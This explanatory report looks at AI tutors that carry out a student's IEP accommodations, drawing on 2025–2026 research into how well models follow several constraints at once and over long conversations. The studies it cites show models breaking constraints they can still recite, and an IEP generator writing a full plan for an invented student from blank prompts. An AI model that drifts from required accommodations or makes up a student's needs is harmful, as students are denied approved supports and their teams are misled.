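Sometimes the law does not supply the missing information either. In *Are Teachers Required to Provide All Accommodations & Modifications*, a page on Wrightslaw, a website about special education law, a general education teacher asks whether a plan with "word bank" marked on it means that every test and activity must include one. The teacher also asks whether an assignment can rule out calculators.

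Pete Wright, the attorney who answers, says the statute, regulations and case law contain no clear answer. Like the IRIS Center, he looks to what the task is meant to measure. If a student with severe dysgraphia, a disability that affects writing, must write a history essay by hand, the essay partly measures the disability, so typing may be appropriate. He advises teachers who had no part in writing a plan to take such questions to the IEP team. A court may have ruled on a particular word bank since Wright last revised the page in 2016, but a ruling on one student's plan would not settle what another's means.

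Line 4 of Maya's plan is more specific than a tick beside "word bank" because it mentions vocabulary tests. It is still unclear whether the line covers a history test with one vocabulary section, or a five-word practice quiz that the assistant makes up during a lesson.

The IEP team, or a case manager acting for it, should decide what the line covers before the assistant applies it. If a vendor reads the line too narrowly, the school may fail to implement the plan, and if the vendor reads it too broadly, Maya may get a modification that nobody approved. A teacher can also misread the line, but that affects one class, while a software setting repeats the error in every class that uses it. It makes sense for the teacher to label each task, because only the teacher knows whether Friday's quiz is meant to measure recall or recognition. If team members discover that they meant different things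 by the line, they may have to amend the plan.

No single default is safe when it is unclear whether an accommodation applies. The software can usually allow extra time, since a few unnecessary minutes do little harm. But including a word bank on a recall test would make the score a poor measure of recall, and leaving it out may breach the plan, so the software should hold the quiz and ask whether to include one.

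### The constraint record

A constraint record puts one accommodation into a form that software can act on and people can check. Here are Maya's easiest line and probably her hardest, converted in full with invented details:

| Field | What it holds | Line 1: extra time | Line 2: one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Whom the line covers, as a code | Student 0412 | Student 0412 |
| Trigger | The event that brings the line into force | A quiz with a time limit opens | An answer directs the student to do something |
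| Scope | The subjects, products and tasks covered | All subjects; graded and practice quizzes; not projects | All subjects; live tutoring |
| Requirement | What must or must not happen | Her limit is 1.5 times the class limit, rounded up to a whole minute | Each message asks for one action; the next waits until she replies |
| Exception | When the line gives way | None | None |
| Test | What evidence shows a pass | The quiz log shows the right limit | A reviewer finds no message that asks for two or more actions |
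| Source sentence | The plan's exact words | "Time and a half on quizzes" | "Directions one step at a time" |
| Approver | Who accepted this reading, and when | Case manager for the IEP team, September 8, 2026 | Case manager for the IEP team, September 8, 2026 |
| Expiry | When someone must renew the record | March 12, 2027, or on any amendment | March 12, 2027, or on any amendment |

Trigger and scope are easy to confuse. The trigger is an event, such as a timed quiz opening, and the scope limits where that event counts. The record includes the source sentence because the school must give Maya the accommodations in her plan, even if the record differs. Expiry should prompt a person to renew the record, but the accommodation should stay active because a late annual review does not end the school's duty.

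Converting line 1 loses very little. A teacher who could see that Maya was nearly done might have allowed two more minutes, which a timer won't do. But the conversion requires several decisions that the plan left open. A 15-minute quiz becomes 22.5 minutes, so somebody needs to set a rounding rule. Including practice quizzes is an interpretation, which is why the record needs an approver. Line 7 can also affect her time, because it requires the software to offer Maya a break twenty minutes into a 30-minute quiz. The plan doesn't specify whether the clock stops during the break. If the clock keeps running, a five-minute break would use up a sixth of her time.

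Line 2 is harder to test because "one action" is hardly clearer than "one step". "Open your book to page 40 and read the first paragraph" is one sentence with two actions. "Solve 2x + 3 = 11" is one instruction that requires at least two operations. A program that counted numbered items or verbs would pass the algebra problem, even though it may be too much for Maya to hold in her head. It would fail "take your pencil and underline the verb", which is probably fine for her. So a person or a second model needs to judge the steps, using examples of acceptable ones from someone who has taught Maya.

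A good teacher makes the steps bigger as Maya gets more confident and smaller when she gets stuck, without thinking about it. The conversion also loses this adjustment, because the record fixes the number of steps per message but not their size. The record may also keep Maya from seeing the whole task, and a student with ADHD might work better if she knew that four steps remained. If her team wants her to see that number, someone has to add it. Worksheets need a separate record, since the next step can't be withheld on paper until Maya replies. One step per box might be enough for them.

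The school gains an agreed reading of the plan that Maya's parents can see before anything goes wrong. In the Colorado case, the parents and staff discovered only after a complaint that they understood "positive peer model" differently.

### Formats that already exist

Test software already exchanges part of this information. The consortium 1EdTech (formerly IMS Global) sets technical standards for education software. Its Access for All standard includes a profile of one person's needs and preferences (PNP), which a testing program can use to adjust its settings for that person. IMS Global's *Access for All (AfA) Personal Needs and Preferences (PNP) Information Model* (2021) defines about 50 entries for this profile, from captions and braille to an on-screen calculator.

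The entries describe what a person needs in order to use the material and leave out the diagnosis. IMS Global reasons that a program cannot determine from a student's blindness whether the student reads braille.

Line 1 fits the format almost perfectly. The entry for additional testing time takes a multiplier, a fixed number of minutes or "unlimited", and Maya's multiplier is 1.5. Lines 3 and 8 fit fairly well because the format has settings for speech and the calculator. It also has an entry for breaks. 1EdTech's *Online Assessment* describes a certification that schools can ask vendors for, which covers extra time and breaks among other features.

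The rest of Maya's plan fits the format poorly. The nearest entry to line 2 is "additional directions", which requests extra guidance and might give her more text to read at once. The format has an entry for a glossary, which is not the same as a word bank. No entry covers grading, so line 5 has no equivalent. The format's prohibitions turn off software features such as a spell checker, but they cannot stop a teacher from calling on Maya to read. Exceptions are possible only indirectly. A student can have different profiles for different settings, such as mathematics and language exams, so a school could approximate line 8 by making a separate profile for tests of calculation. The format has no standard entries for the source sentence, the approver or the expiry date. Vendors may add their own, but another company's software could not interpret them.

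A more basic mismatch is who controls the profile. The 2021 specification recommends that people be able to change, replace or completely remove their own profiles. That suits a preference but not line 2, which Maya can't cancel. 1EdTech states that a PNP is not an IEP or a Section 504 plan, because it lists which supports a person needs but not why. A district could still use the format for the lines that fit and keep constraint records for the others.

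### How well models hit a measurable target

Even a line that contains a number needs careful wording. "About 200 words" can be tested only once someone sets a tolerance. *UNSPECIFIC* (2026), a test of instruction following, allows 10 percent either way. It also counts a constraint as failed if it is only partly met or if the case is uncertain. A school could be equally strict about line 2, but this would produce some false alarms. "Shortened assignments", a phrase from the Colorado plan, can't be checked until somebody specifies a length.

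Models have sometimes failed even at simple counting. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested GPT-4o on one measurable instruction at a time. The model included required keywords 98 percent of the time but wrote the required number of sentences only 73 percent of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may count much better.

Reading level is the most relevant target for schools, and the recent evidence on it is poor. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, asked three models for passages of 300 or 600 words at five levels of difficulty. They scored each passage with the average of four readability formulas, which give a result in US school grades, and counted a hit if the average fell inside a band such as grades 6 to 8. Each model wrote 38 passages:

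| Model | Passages in the requested reading band | Average error in length |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| grok-4.1-fast | 21.1% | 7.5% |
| gemini-3-flash | 31.6% | 11.9% |

The length figures slightly overstate how well the models followed length instructions. Zhou and colleagues had found in pilot runs that passages came out short, so they had their system request up to 40 percent more words than the target and try again when the result fell outside a set range. The system made no corrections for reading level.

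Passages written for the two easiest reading levels came out roughly 2 to 3 grades below the middle of the band, while those for the two hardest came out 9 to 12 grades above it. The easiest band was grades 6 to 8, where Maya's class works, so a teacher who asked for a grade 7 passage would typically have got one at about grade 4 or 5. If only Maya received that passage, it would be an accidental modification.

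Models hit the band far more often when code checked their edits. In a second experiment, the program measured an existing passage, prompted the model to replace words or restructure sentences, and accepted an edit only if it moved the score toward the band and kept enough of the names, numbers and keywords. In 80 runs for each model, gpt-5-mini hit the band 92.5 percent of the time, deepseek-v3.2 95 percent and grok-4.1-fast 98.8 percent, after fewer than two rounds of editing on average. The first experiment started from a blank page and the second from a finished passage, but that difference does not easily explain a gap of more than 60 points for the two models tested in both. These were mostly small, fast models, and the strongest models of late 2026 might need less correction.

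Zhou and colleagues are frank that the program was steering toward the same score that they used to judge success. They did not ask any readers whether the passages had become easier. One of the four formulas, Flesch–Kincaid, shows why this matters:

Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

At 1.4 syllables per word, cutting the average sentence from 16 words to 12 lowers the reading grade from 7.2 to 5.6, even if the ideas are just as difficult and the shorter sentences no longer show how those ideas connect. Zhou and colleagues point out that an edit could also pass the check on names and numbers after changing "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent." So a record can store the reading level as a number, but a teacher should review some of the passages that pass.

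### When the plan itself is wrong

All of this assumes that the plan describes what Maya needs. The growing use of AI to draft plans makes that assumption less comfortable.

In *From Chalkboards to Algorithms*, Smith, Obinna and colleagues (2025) tested two products that schools in Colorado could buy, MagicSchool's IEP generator and Playground IEP's CoPilot. The Georgetown University team wrote 20 prompts, each about a sample student with a different disability, and generated 200 plans. They kept the disability description fixed while varying gender, race, grade and religion. MagicSchool passes requests to several companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and CoPilot uses ChatGPT. The paper does not give the model versions.

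MagicSchool's plans were often generic where they should have been individual. Between 87 and 90 percent of them, depending on the type of disability, set the student a target success rate of 80 percent, though no prompt had suggested that figure. Every CoPilot plan had an annual goal, three quarterly benchmarks and three activities for each benchmark.

The content within that structure varied when it should not have. Smith and colleagues gave CoPilot the same description of a ten-year-old Jewish student with ADHD several times. One plan let him miss school for religious holidays without academic penalty, while another offered no religious accommodations and sent him to a discussion group. When they submitted ten blank prompts, CoPilot still wrote plans, including one for an invented fifth grader who needed help with self-regulation. Mian and Obinna add in a companion summary, *Schools Using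 AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students*, that MagicSchool attributed sensory problems to students with autism whose prompts had not mentioned any.

The evidence for bias is weaker than the evidence for inconsistency. From the same dyslexia prompt, MagicSchool gave a girl the goal of planning paragraphs with graphic organizers and a boy the goal of reading grade-level texts aloud with 90 percent accuracy. Smith and colleagues present such pairs as signs of gender bias. But Mian and Obinna never got the same output twice from the same input, so one pair can't show whether bias or chance caused the difference, though even chance differences would be a problem for a student like Maya.

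The Georgetown team credited MagicSchool with choosing accommodations that suited each disability, such as reading and writing support for dyslexia. The team had no teacher-written plans for comparison, and it notes that people also overuse the 80 percent figure. Generic plans predate chatbots. Blad reports that conventional IEP software has long offered drop-down menus of ready-made goals. Olivia Coleman of the University of Central Florida, who is reviewing 1,100 anonymized IEPs from before consumer AI, can often tell from repeated phrases that one teacher wrote a whole cluster of them. Zirkel told Disability Scoop for *Concerns Raised As Teachers Increasingly Use AI To Write IEPs* (2025) that AI has much the same drawback as other IEP software: limits on customization may stop a school from meeting a student's individual needs.

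Coleman got more favourable results in a study with Danielle Waterfield of the University of Virginia. The study involved 56 special educators in 22 states. According to Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs*, experienced teachers wrote goals from a student profile and then used ChatGPT to draft goals from the same information. The researchers compared the two sets on six dimensions, including clarity, measurability and timeliness, and found no statistically significant difference in quality. Most of the teachers thought the AI goals were at least as good as a special education teacher's.

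That result does not show that the two sets were equally good, since a study of this size could miss a modest difference. It is also compatible with the Georgetown findings, because a goal with an 80 percent success rate could score well for clarity and measurability even if every other student has the same one. And because the teachers worked from a profile, nobody could check the goals against a child's progress in class. The study also compared only goals, not the accommodations that an assistant would have to carry out.

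A constraint record cannot reveal an error in the plan itself, because its source sentence comes from that plan. Suppose a generator had put a break every 20 minutes into Maya's IEP because plans for ADHD often include one, but she needed a break every ten. The assistant could offer every break on time and pass every test in the record, and Maya would still be unable to concentrate for half of each lesson.

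## Following several constraints at once and over a long conversation

Suppose a school has settled what each of Maya's lines means and puts the right records in the assistant's context every time she types. The assistant still has to follow several lines in one answer, along with the teacher's own instructions, and keep doing so until the lesson ends. Researchers tested both abilities a good deal in 2026, but they used constraints such as "never use bullet points" instead of accommodations, and no students took part. The results therefore tell us more about how failures happen than about how often Maya would meet them.

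### The arithmetic of eight lines

Suppose an assistant meets each of eight constraints in 98 percent of its answers, and that failing one makes it no likelier to fail another. The chance that an answer meets all eight is then:

0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

That 85 percent is the all-constraints pass rate, so about one answer in seven would break at least one of the eight constraints, even though the score on each constraint looks excellent. To meet all eight in 99 percent of answers, the assistant would have to meet each one about 99.9 percent of the time.

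Maya's eight lines rarely all apply at once. A long vocabulary quiz might involve five of them (time, directions, audio, word bank and breaks), which gives the assistant about a 90 percent chance of following all five. But the probabilities also multiply across the messages in a lesson. An assistant that follows line 2 in 98 percent of its messages has only a 36 percent chance of following it in every message of a 50-message session.

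The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but real ones aren't. With eight constraints at 98 percent each, the share of answers that meet all eight could be anywhere from 84 percent, if no answer breaks more than one constraint, to 98 percent, if every answer that breaks one constraint breaks all eight. Assuming independence gives a figure close to the bottom of that range.

Failures tend to cluster because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose nine in ten of Maya's answers are easy and the assistant meets every line in them, but in the rest it meets each line only 80 percent of the time. Each line still averages 98 percent, and the all-constraints pass rate rises to nearly 92 percent. But Maya is worse off in the hard lessons, where five answers in six would break at least one line.

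Constraints can also conflict, which lowers the compliance rate. Line 7 requires the software to offer a break, and line 2 allows only one action per message. "Underline the verb, or take a break if you'd like one" satisfies line 7 but arguably breaks line 2.

### Several constraints in one answer

The leading models now score close to 100 percent on IFEval, a 2023 benchmark whose instructions a program can check, so it no longer separates them. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test built from conversations with 4 to 10 user messages. One half has 1,245 tasks, each with one to three formatting constraints. The user states them at different points in the conversation, and the final answer must meet them all. The team kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had satisfied every constraint in at least one of eight attempts, so each task is known to be possible.

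The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4 percent of these tasks:

| Model | One constraint | Two | Three | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3% | 32.4% | 22.8% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6% | 23.9% | 13.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 11.9% |
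| Average of all 14 | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% | 25.1% |

These figures don't fit the independence assumption. Claude Opus 4.6 met a single constraint 40.7 percent of the time and three together 15.3 percent of the time, whereas independence predicts 0.407³, or 6.7 percent, for three. At three constraints, 12 of the 14 models kept about a third of their single-constraint rate, whether they started at 16 percent or 41 percent, and the two Gemini models kept about half. Under independence, weaker models would keep a much smaller share than stronger ones, with Opus keeping 17 percent and Qwen3 32B less than 3 percent.

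Xu and colleagues ran their own version of this check, and every model scored higher than the simple product. They attribute this to failures clustering in hard tasks. Of the 1,168 tasks they analyzed, 36 percent were failed by all 14 models and 4 percent by none.

The constraints are odd. One requires each sentence to begin with the last word of the previous one, which is not something an IEP team would ask for. The other half of the benchmark is closer to Maya's plan. It has 1,471 tasks with instructions about qualities such as tone, audience and persona, usually about six per task, and other models judge most of the answers. The 14 models met 90.6 percent of individual instructions but passed only about 65 percent of tasks on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing 76.5 percent. It met every instruction in 84 percent of tasks with one to three instructions and in 51 percent of those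 with 15 or more.

Turning on reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers, raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on the formatting tasks from 22.3 to 37.6 percent. It also made the model produce about eight times as much text, so a student would notice the wait.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 constraints in a single request and used a program to check each one. A typical request was for a short essay with exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e" and no word longer than eight letters. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, met all the constraints at least half the time when given up to six, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so when given up to five. Twelve of the 15 models met all the constraints less than half the time when given three.

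With eight constraints, Vasileva found that the models, pooled together, met each one about 41 percent of the time and all eight 5.7 percent of the time. These figures seem to conflict with the paper's conclusion that failures are nearly independent, since independent failures at that rate would mean meeting all eight less than 0.1 percent of the time (0.41⁸). Pooling probably explains the difference, because a few strong models supply most of the perfect answers while weak ones lower the average, so neither figure describes any particular model.

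The number of constraints a model can follow depends heavily on their type. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini, a small and older model, lists of rules that each swapped one word for another in meaningless text. The model could follow about 37 of these rules at once while making 95 percent of the replacements correctly. Unlike swapping a word, which is a local decision, counting paragraphs or keeping to one step requires tracking the whole answer while writing it. Vasileva found that performance on structural constraints like these fell about twice as fast as performance on word constraints when the list grew.

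Newer models do better, at least on Vasileva's test. Across all list lengths, GPT-5.2 met every constraint in 18.8 percent of answers and GPT-5.5 in 64.2 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 31.6 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 in 49.6 percent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are the newest models in any of these studies, and the companies have since released stronger ones, so an assistant that a school buys now would probably follow constraints more often than the studies found.

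### Does compliance fade as the conversation grows?

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) uses the longest conversations. The team extracted constraints from real chats, such as avoiding the word "and" or writing two paragraphs, and left out any that models tend to satisfy without being asked. They simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, where a turn is one user message and its reply. After each turn, a model judge, which makes some mistakes, decided whether the reply met every constraint in force.

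The researchers tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best overall. The table gives the fall in the share of fully compliant answers between turn 1 and turn 50, in percentage points:

| Constraints in the conversation | Average fall, 11 models | Fall, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, stated at the start | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Three, stated at the start | 37.5 | 24.4 |
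| One at the start, two more added ten turns apart | 65.4 | 40.0 |
| One at a time, replaced every ten turns | 22.7 | 11.5 |
| Random additions and replacements | 27.2 | 9.0 |

Individual models varied widely around the average. With one constraint, GLM-4.7-Flash lost 4.5 points and Gemma3-4B, a very small model, lost 54.5. The 65-point fall is also partly due to the added constraints, because it compares the first answer under one constraint with the fiftieth answer under three.

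Truncation may have caused some of the fall. When a conversation outgrew a model's context limit, the software dropped the earliest turns, which could include the one that stated the constraint. With a single constraint, GPT-oss-120B's conversations averaged 95,000 tokens, and its compliance fell by 35.5 points. But truncation can't explain all of the fall. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accepts more than a million tokens, and its compliance still fell by 10.5 points. Compliance also fell in the conversations with random changes, where the constraints in force were never more than about 15 turns old.

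Xu and colleagues found no such decline. In conversations of 4 to 10 user messages, length had no detectable effect on how often models met a constraint. The estimated change was an increase of half a point per message, well within the margin of error. Models also met constraints from the opening message about as often as those they had just received.

### When the assistant can recite the constraint it breaks

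If a school checks an assistant by asking it what accommodations Maya has, *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) gives good reason not to rely on the reply.

Zhu and Yuan's benchmark, StateTrack-Bench, sets one lasting constraint early in a conversation. Later messages stay on the same subject and never repeat the constraint, but they encourage answers that break it. For example, after a rule to answer in exactly three bullet points, the user asks for the pros and cons of each approach. Zhu and Yuan tested seven models at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, with 125 test answers per model. An answer passed only if it followed the constraint and did what the user had just asked.

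Scores ranged from 62.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100 percent for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, with GPT-5.4 at 94.4 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 90.4 percent. Whenever a model failed, the researchers asked it to list its active constraints in a copy of the same conversation. In 70 of the 79 failures, or 88.6 percent, the model could still state the constraint it had broken. Gemini accounted for 47 of the failures, but the result was similar for the other models, which could state the constraint in 27 of 32 cases.

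In one example, a user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product costing more than $50, and it later recommended $349 headphones. In another, Gemini had to answer in numbered lists of exactly three items but added a sentence of caveats. A tutor that gives Maya one step and then adds "after that, you'll need to…" would make the same kind of mistake.

The exact percentage deserves some caution, because the measured ability to recite a rule depends on how someone asks and which conversations they sample. In a separate check of ten answers per model, Zhu and Yuan found that Gemini could state its constraint in none of the ten and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only one, though both often obeyed it. In at least one case, Claude refused to disclose the constraint. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) describes the same general pattern in another benchmark, DriftBench, where models accurately restated constraints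 while violating them.

The seven-model average barely changed with conversation length, from 90.9 percent at turn 3 to 90.0 percent at turn 12. In a pilot that tested three of the models on 40 scenarios with longer conversations, DeepSeek-v4-Flash had dropped to 95 percent by turn 50, GPT-5.4 to 82.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 32.5 percent. A further check tested the six models other than Gemini on numerical, formatting and logical rules. They complied 94.4 percent of the time at turn 12 and 90.3 percent at turn 50. Each model gave only 12 answers at each length, so one more failure would lower its score by about eight points.

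In that last check, the models could state every numerical rule at turn 50 but followed those rules only 79 percent of the time. All five failures involved counting something in the answer they were writing.

### Requirements and prohibitions

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether models follow constraints that tell them to do something as reliably as constraints that tell them to avoid something. In a scripted conversation about a fault in a web application, the model opened a policy file at turn 2 with eight formatting rules, three of them requirements and five prohibitions. The user asked for a detailed report on the fault at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, and a program checked the report against all eight rules. Gamage ran a separate set of about 30 conversations per model for each of these turns.

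The most striking results come from Mistral Large 3:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| Never use code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| Never use headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Never use the first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
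| End with an audit tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |

The paper's title generalises from this contrast, but the table only partly supports it. Of the five prohibitions, compliance fell sharply for the bans on bullet points and code blocks and slightly for the ban on headers. The other two were followed about as well as the requirements. A model would naturally use bullet points and code blocks in a technical report, but it can easily avoid "however". The policy file also said to use numbered lists only, so the ban on bullet points, the rule with the largest drop, was partly a requirement.

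Gemma 4 31B followed every rule 100 percent of the time at every conversation length. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60 to 10 percent, but it also left out the required audit tag more than half the time even at turn 5. Nemotron 120B's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell and then rose again. Gamage recorded results for each rule in only four of the 12 models tested, including these three.

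A 2026 study by Mittal, which Kutomanov reviews, points the other way. Mittal gave models a demanding second task alongside their formatting instructions. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, while compliance with requirements that models had to meet at the end of an answer fell the most, by up to 50 percent. Mittal's and Gamage's findings could both be right, because Mittal varied the difficulty of the work and Gamage varied the length of the conversation. A designer shouldn't assume that a model is more likely to break Maya's prohibitions than her other instructions. How strongly an instruction goes against the model's habits is probably a better guide to whether the model will follow it.

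### Why a constraint loses its influence

The usual explanation for fading is diluted attention. To write each new token, a language model assigns weights to the earlier tokens in its context, and each set of weights adds up to one. As the conversation grows, more text shares the same total. Conversations in the one-constraint part of SEQUOR average 41,000 tokens. In a conversation of that length, Maya's eight lines, at about 100 tokens, would be about 0.25% of the text. But a model can put a lot of weight on a few important words, so a small share of the text doesn't necessarily have little influence.

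A second possibility is that a model's earlier answers reinforce themselves, because models tend to continue patterns in their context, including their own. An answer that contains the incident number gives the next answer an example to copy, but an answer that merely omits bullet points does not. If the model uses bullet points once, that answer becomes an example of breaking the instruction. *IHDec* (2026) reports a related effect, in which earlier turns in a format the user had requested weakened the effect of the system prompt's instructions. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) uses the term "attention pollution" for interference from earlier errors and distracting text.

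Competition between constraints would work within a single answer, as with Maya's break offer and her one step at a time.

The evidence partly separates these explanations. When Canaverde and colleagues replaced an old constraint with a new one, compliance returned to roughly its turn 1 level, even with 40 turns already in the context. So a long context doesn't prevent a model from following a newly stated constraint. But compliance then fell faster than it had at the start. By turn 50, fewer than ten turns after the last replacement, average compliance was already 22.7 points below turn 1. Distance from the instruction alone shouldn't make a recent constraint fade that quickly. Something about the accumulated text was reducing compliance, plausibly the dozens of earlier answers written under other constraints.

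Gamage tried to separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its content. Adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools to the context, roughly 10,000 tokens, made breaches more common in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Adding 20 bland descriptions that were longer had about 38 percent of that effect in Gemini and none in Llama. In these models, relevant-looking text increased breaches more than length alone did. If this carries over, a lesson about spelling rules might interfere with line 5 more than an equally long lesson about volcanoes would.

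Gamage did not separate self-reinforcement from diluted attention, and says so. Each model worked from its own earlier answers, so at turn 16 it could still imitate a slip from turn 10. A clean test would put flawless earlier answers into the context and check whether compliance still faded. Xu and colleagues came fairly close to this. They had a strong model write the earlier answers in advance and gave every tested model the same ones. In the published formatting example, those answers follow the constraints. Compliance didn't fade, which is what self-reinforcement predicts, but the conversations were short, so diluted attention could explain the result equally well.

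Vasileva tested whether constraints compete by checking whether failures on pairs of them were correlated, positively or negatively, and found very weak links, with an average correlation of 0.067. Most of the positive links came from shared features, because a response with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on that number. Yet each additional constraint cut the average success rate on the others by about 8 percent, so a longer list makes each constraint harder to follow, even if no particular pair is responsible. The test also excluded incompatible combinations in advance, which meant rejecting about 98 percent of the candidate sets at 12 constraints, whereas nobody screens an IEP, a rubric and a system prompt for compatibility.

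### Why the studies disagree about length

The four studies of conversations measured different things:

| Study | Longest conversation | Constraints in force | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 10 user messages | 1–3 | None detected |
| Zhu and Yuan | 12 turns, with small pilots to 50 | 1 | Little on average to turn 12, larger in some models by turn 50 |
| Gamage | 25 turns | 8 | Severe for some rules in some models, none in Gemma 4 31B |
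| Canaverde and colleagues | 50 turns | 1–3 | Average fall of 26 points with one constraint |

Some of the disagreement comes from how many turns each study tested. The two studies that stopped at 10 or 12 turns found little change on average, while compliance fell in most of the tests that went to 50. But the number of turns can't explain all of the disagreement, because Mistral Large 3's compliance on bullet points had already fallen from 73 to 53 percent by turn 10.

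Tokens may be a better measure of conversation length than turns. Across Gamage's conversations, the amount of text in the context predicted failure, and the number of turns added nothing to the prediction. This matters for Maya because line 2 produces many very short turns. Fifty exchanges of 80 tokens each come to 4,000 tokens, about a tenth of an average conversation in SEQUOR. If tokens matter more than turns, a tutoring session that follows line 2 is an easier case than its number of messages suggests, while an hour of pasting in drafts of a history essay would be a harder one.

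Results also depend on which constraints a study tests. Canaverde and colleagues kept only constraints that go against a model's defaults, so models could easily drift back to the defaults. Zhu and Yuan included facts that the model only had to remember, and models did best on those.

Measured compliance also depends on how answers are scored. Zhu and Yuan counted an answer as a failure if it obeyed the constraint but did the immediate task badly. In their check of ten answers, DeepSeek-v4-Flash kept to the constraint every time but passed overall only five times, so a low score on their test does not always mean that a model broke the constraint. Model judges can instead overstate compliance. Kutomanov cites a study in which a model judge passed 66 percent of answers to prompts with ten instructions, while a program passed 21 percent.

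Finally, results vary more between models than between studies. Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Large 3 were given the same rules in the same scripted conversation. One kept every rule, while the other ended up breaking one of them four times in five. Training may explain some of this. In *DIAL* (2026), a study of methods for making a model express a chosen quality in its answers, one method's score had dropped to 0.75 by the tenth turn. A version whose training included long conversations stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. A school that wants to know how an assistant behaves at turn 50 would have to test that assistant, because the average of 11 other models won't show it.

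### Repeating the constraint

The simplest remedy is for the application to repeat the constraint. Each time it sends the conversation to the model, it can add Maya's lines next to her latest message, without displaying them in the chat.

Repeating instructions helped older models a lot. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 benchmark with conversations of up to 20 turns, three models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, followed a larger share of the instructions when all of them were repeated at the end of the context. The average gain was 22.3 percentage points, according to Kutomanov. Mittal also found that repeating instructions at the end often restored compliance to between 90 and 100 percent. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions before the point where a model starts to fail, but doesn't report testing this.

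Zhu and Yuan tested a reminder against a more elaborate method that they call structured state anchoring. At every turn the application adds a labelled block that lists the active constraints. It also rewords each constraint as a condition that software can check, and after the model has written an answer it checks the result and allows up to two more attempts. These are the pass rates at turn 12:

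| Model | No remedy | Reminder | Structured state anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96.0% | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 65.6% | 78.4% |

The weakest model gained 24.4 points but still failed more than one answer in five. When a model failed, a reminder fully restored compliance in about half of Gemini's conversations and in two-thirds or more of those from the other models.

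Zhu and Yuan estimate that the labelled block alone produced 62 percent of the improvement, though it added the least overhead of the three parts, making the text about 13 percent longer. Rewording contributed 14 percent, and checking with retries the remaining 24. The full method added more overhead where it had more to correct. With it, Gemini used 47 percent more tokens and took about twice as long to answer.

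Repeating a constraint is a serious problem if the constraint is out of date. Zhu and Yuan ran 35 conversations in which the user cancelled or changed a constraint. With nothing added, the models wrongly followed the old version once. When the application kept inserting the old version, they followed it 26 times (74 percent). When it inserted an updated version, they never followed the old one. If the records behind a reminder system were outdated, repeating Maya's plan at every turn would make the assistant more consistent in following the wrong plan.

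Asking a model to try harder within a single answer helps less. Vasileva found that planning before writing made no difference to how many constraints models could handle. Letting them correct their own answers, or choosing the best of five attempts, delayed the collapse by only one or two constraints. Those results are for formatting puzzles with long lists. Maya has at most eight lines, and an application can include only the ones that the current task triggers. By the arithmetic above, going from eight lines to three at 98 percent each would raise the all-constraints pass rate from 85 to 94 percent. That doesn't count any improvement in how reliably the model follows each line when there are fewer of them.

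### What this means for lines 2, 5 and 6

Line 2 is the most likely to be broken. "Directions one step at a time" is worded as a requirement, but it works like a prohibition in a chat because the assistant must hold back the next step in every message. This goes against models' strong habit of answering a request for help with the whole procedure. It also involves counting within an answer, which caused all the numerical failures at turn 50 in Zhu and Yuan's check. If one message gives four steps, it stays in the context as an example for later ones. Mistral's results on the bullet-point rule are probably the closest match in these studies, and Gemma's perfect record on the same rule shows that the problem isn't inevitable.

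The application can repeat line 2 with every message, which adds about ten tokens each time, and it would make sense to start with the first message instead of waiting for a failure. It could also leave a faulty four-step message out of the conversation it sends back to the model. None of these studies tested that, but it follows from the self-reinforcement account and would be easy to try.

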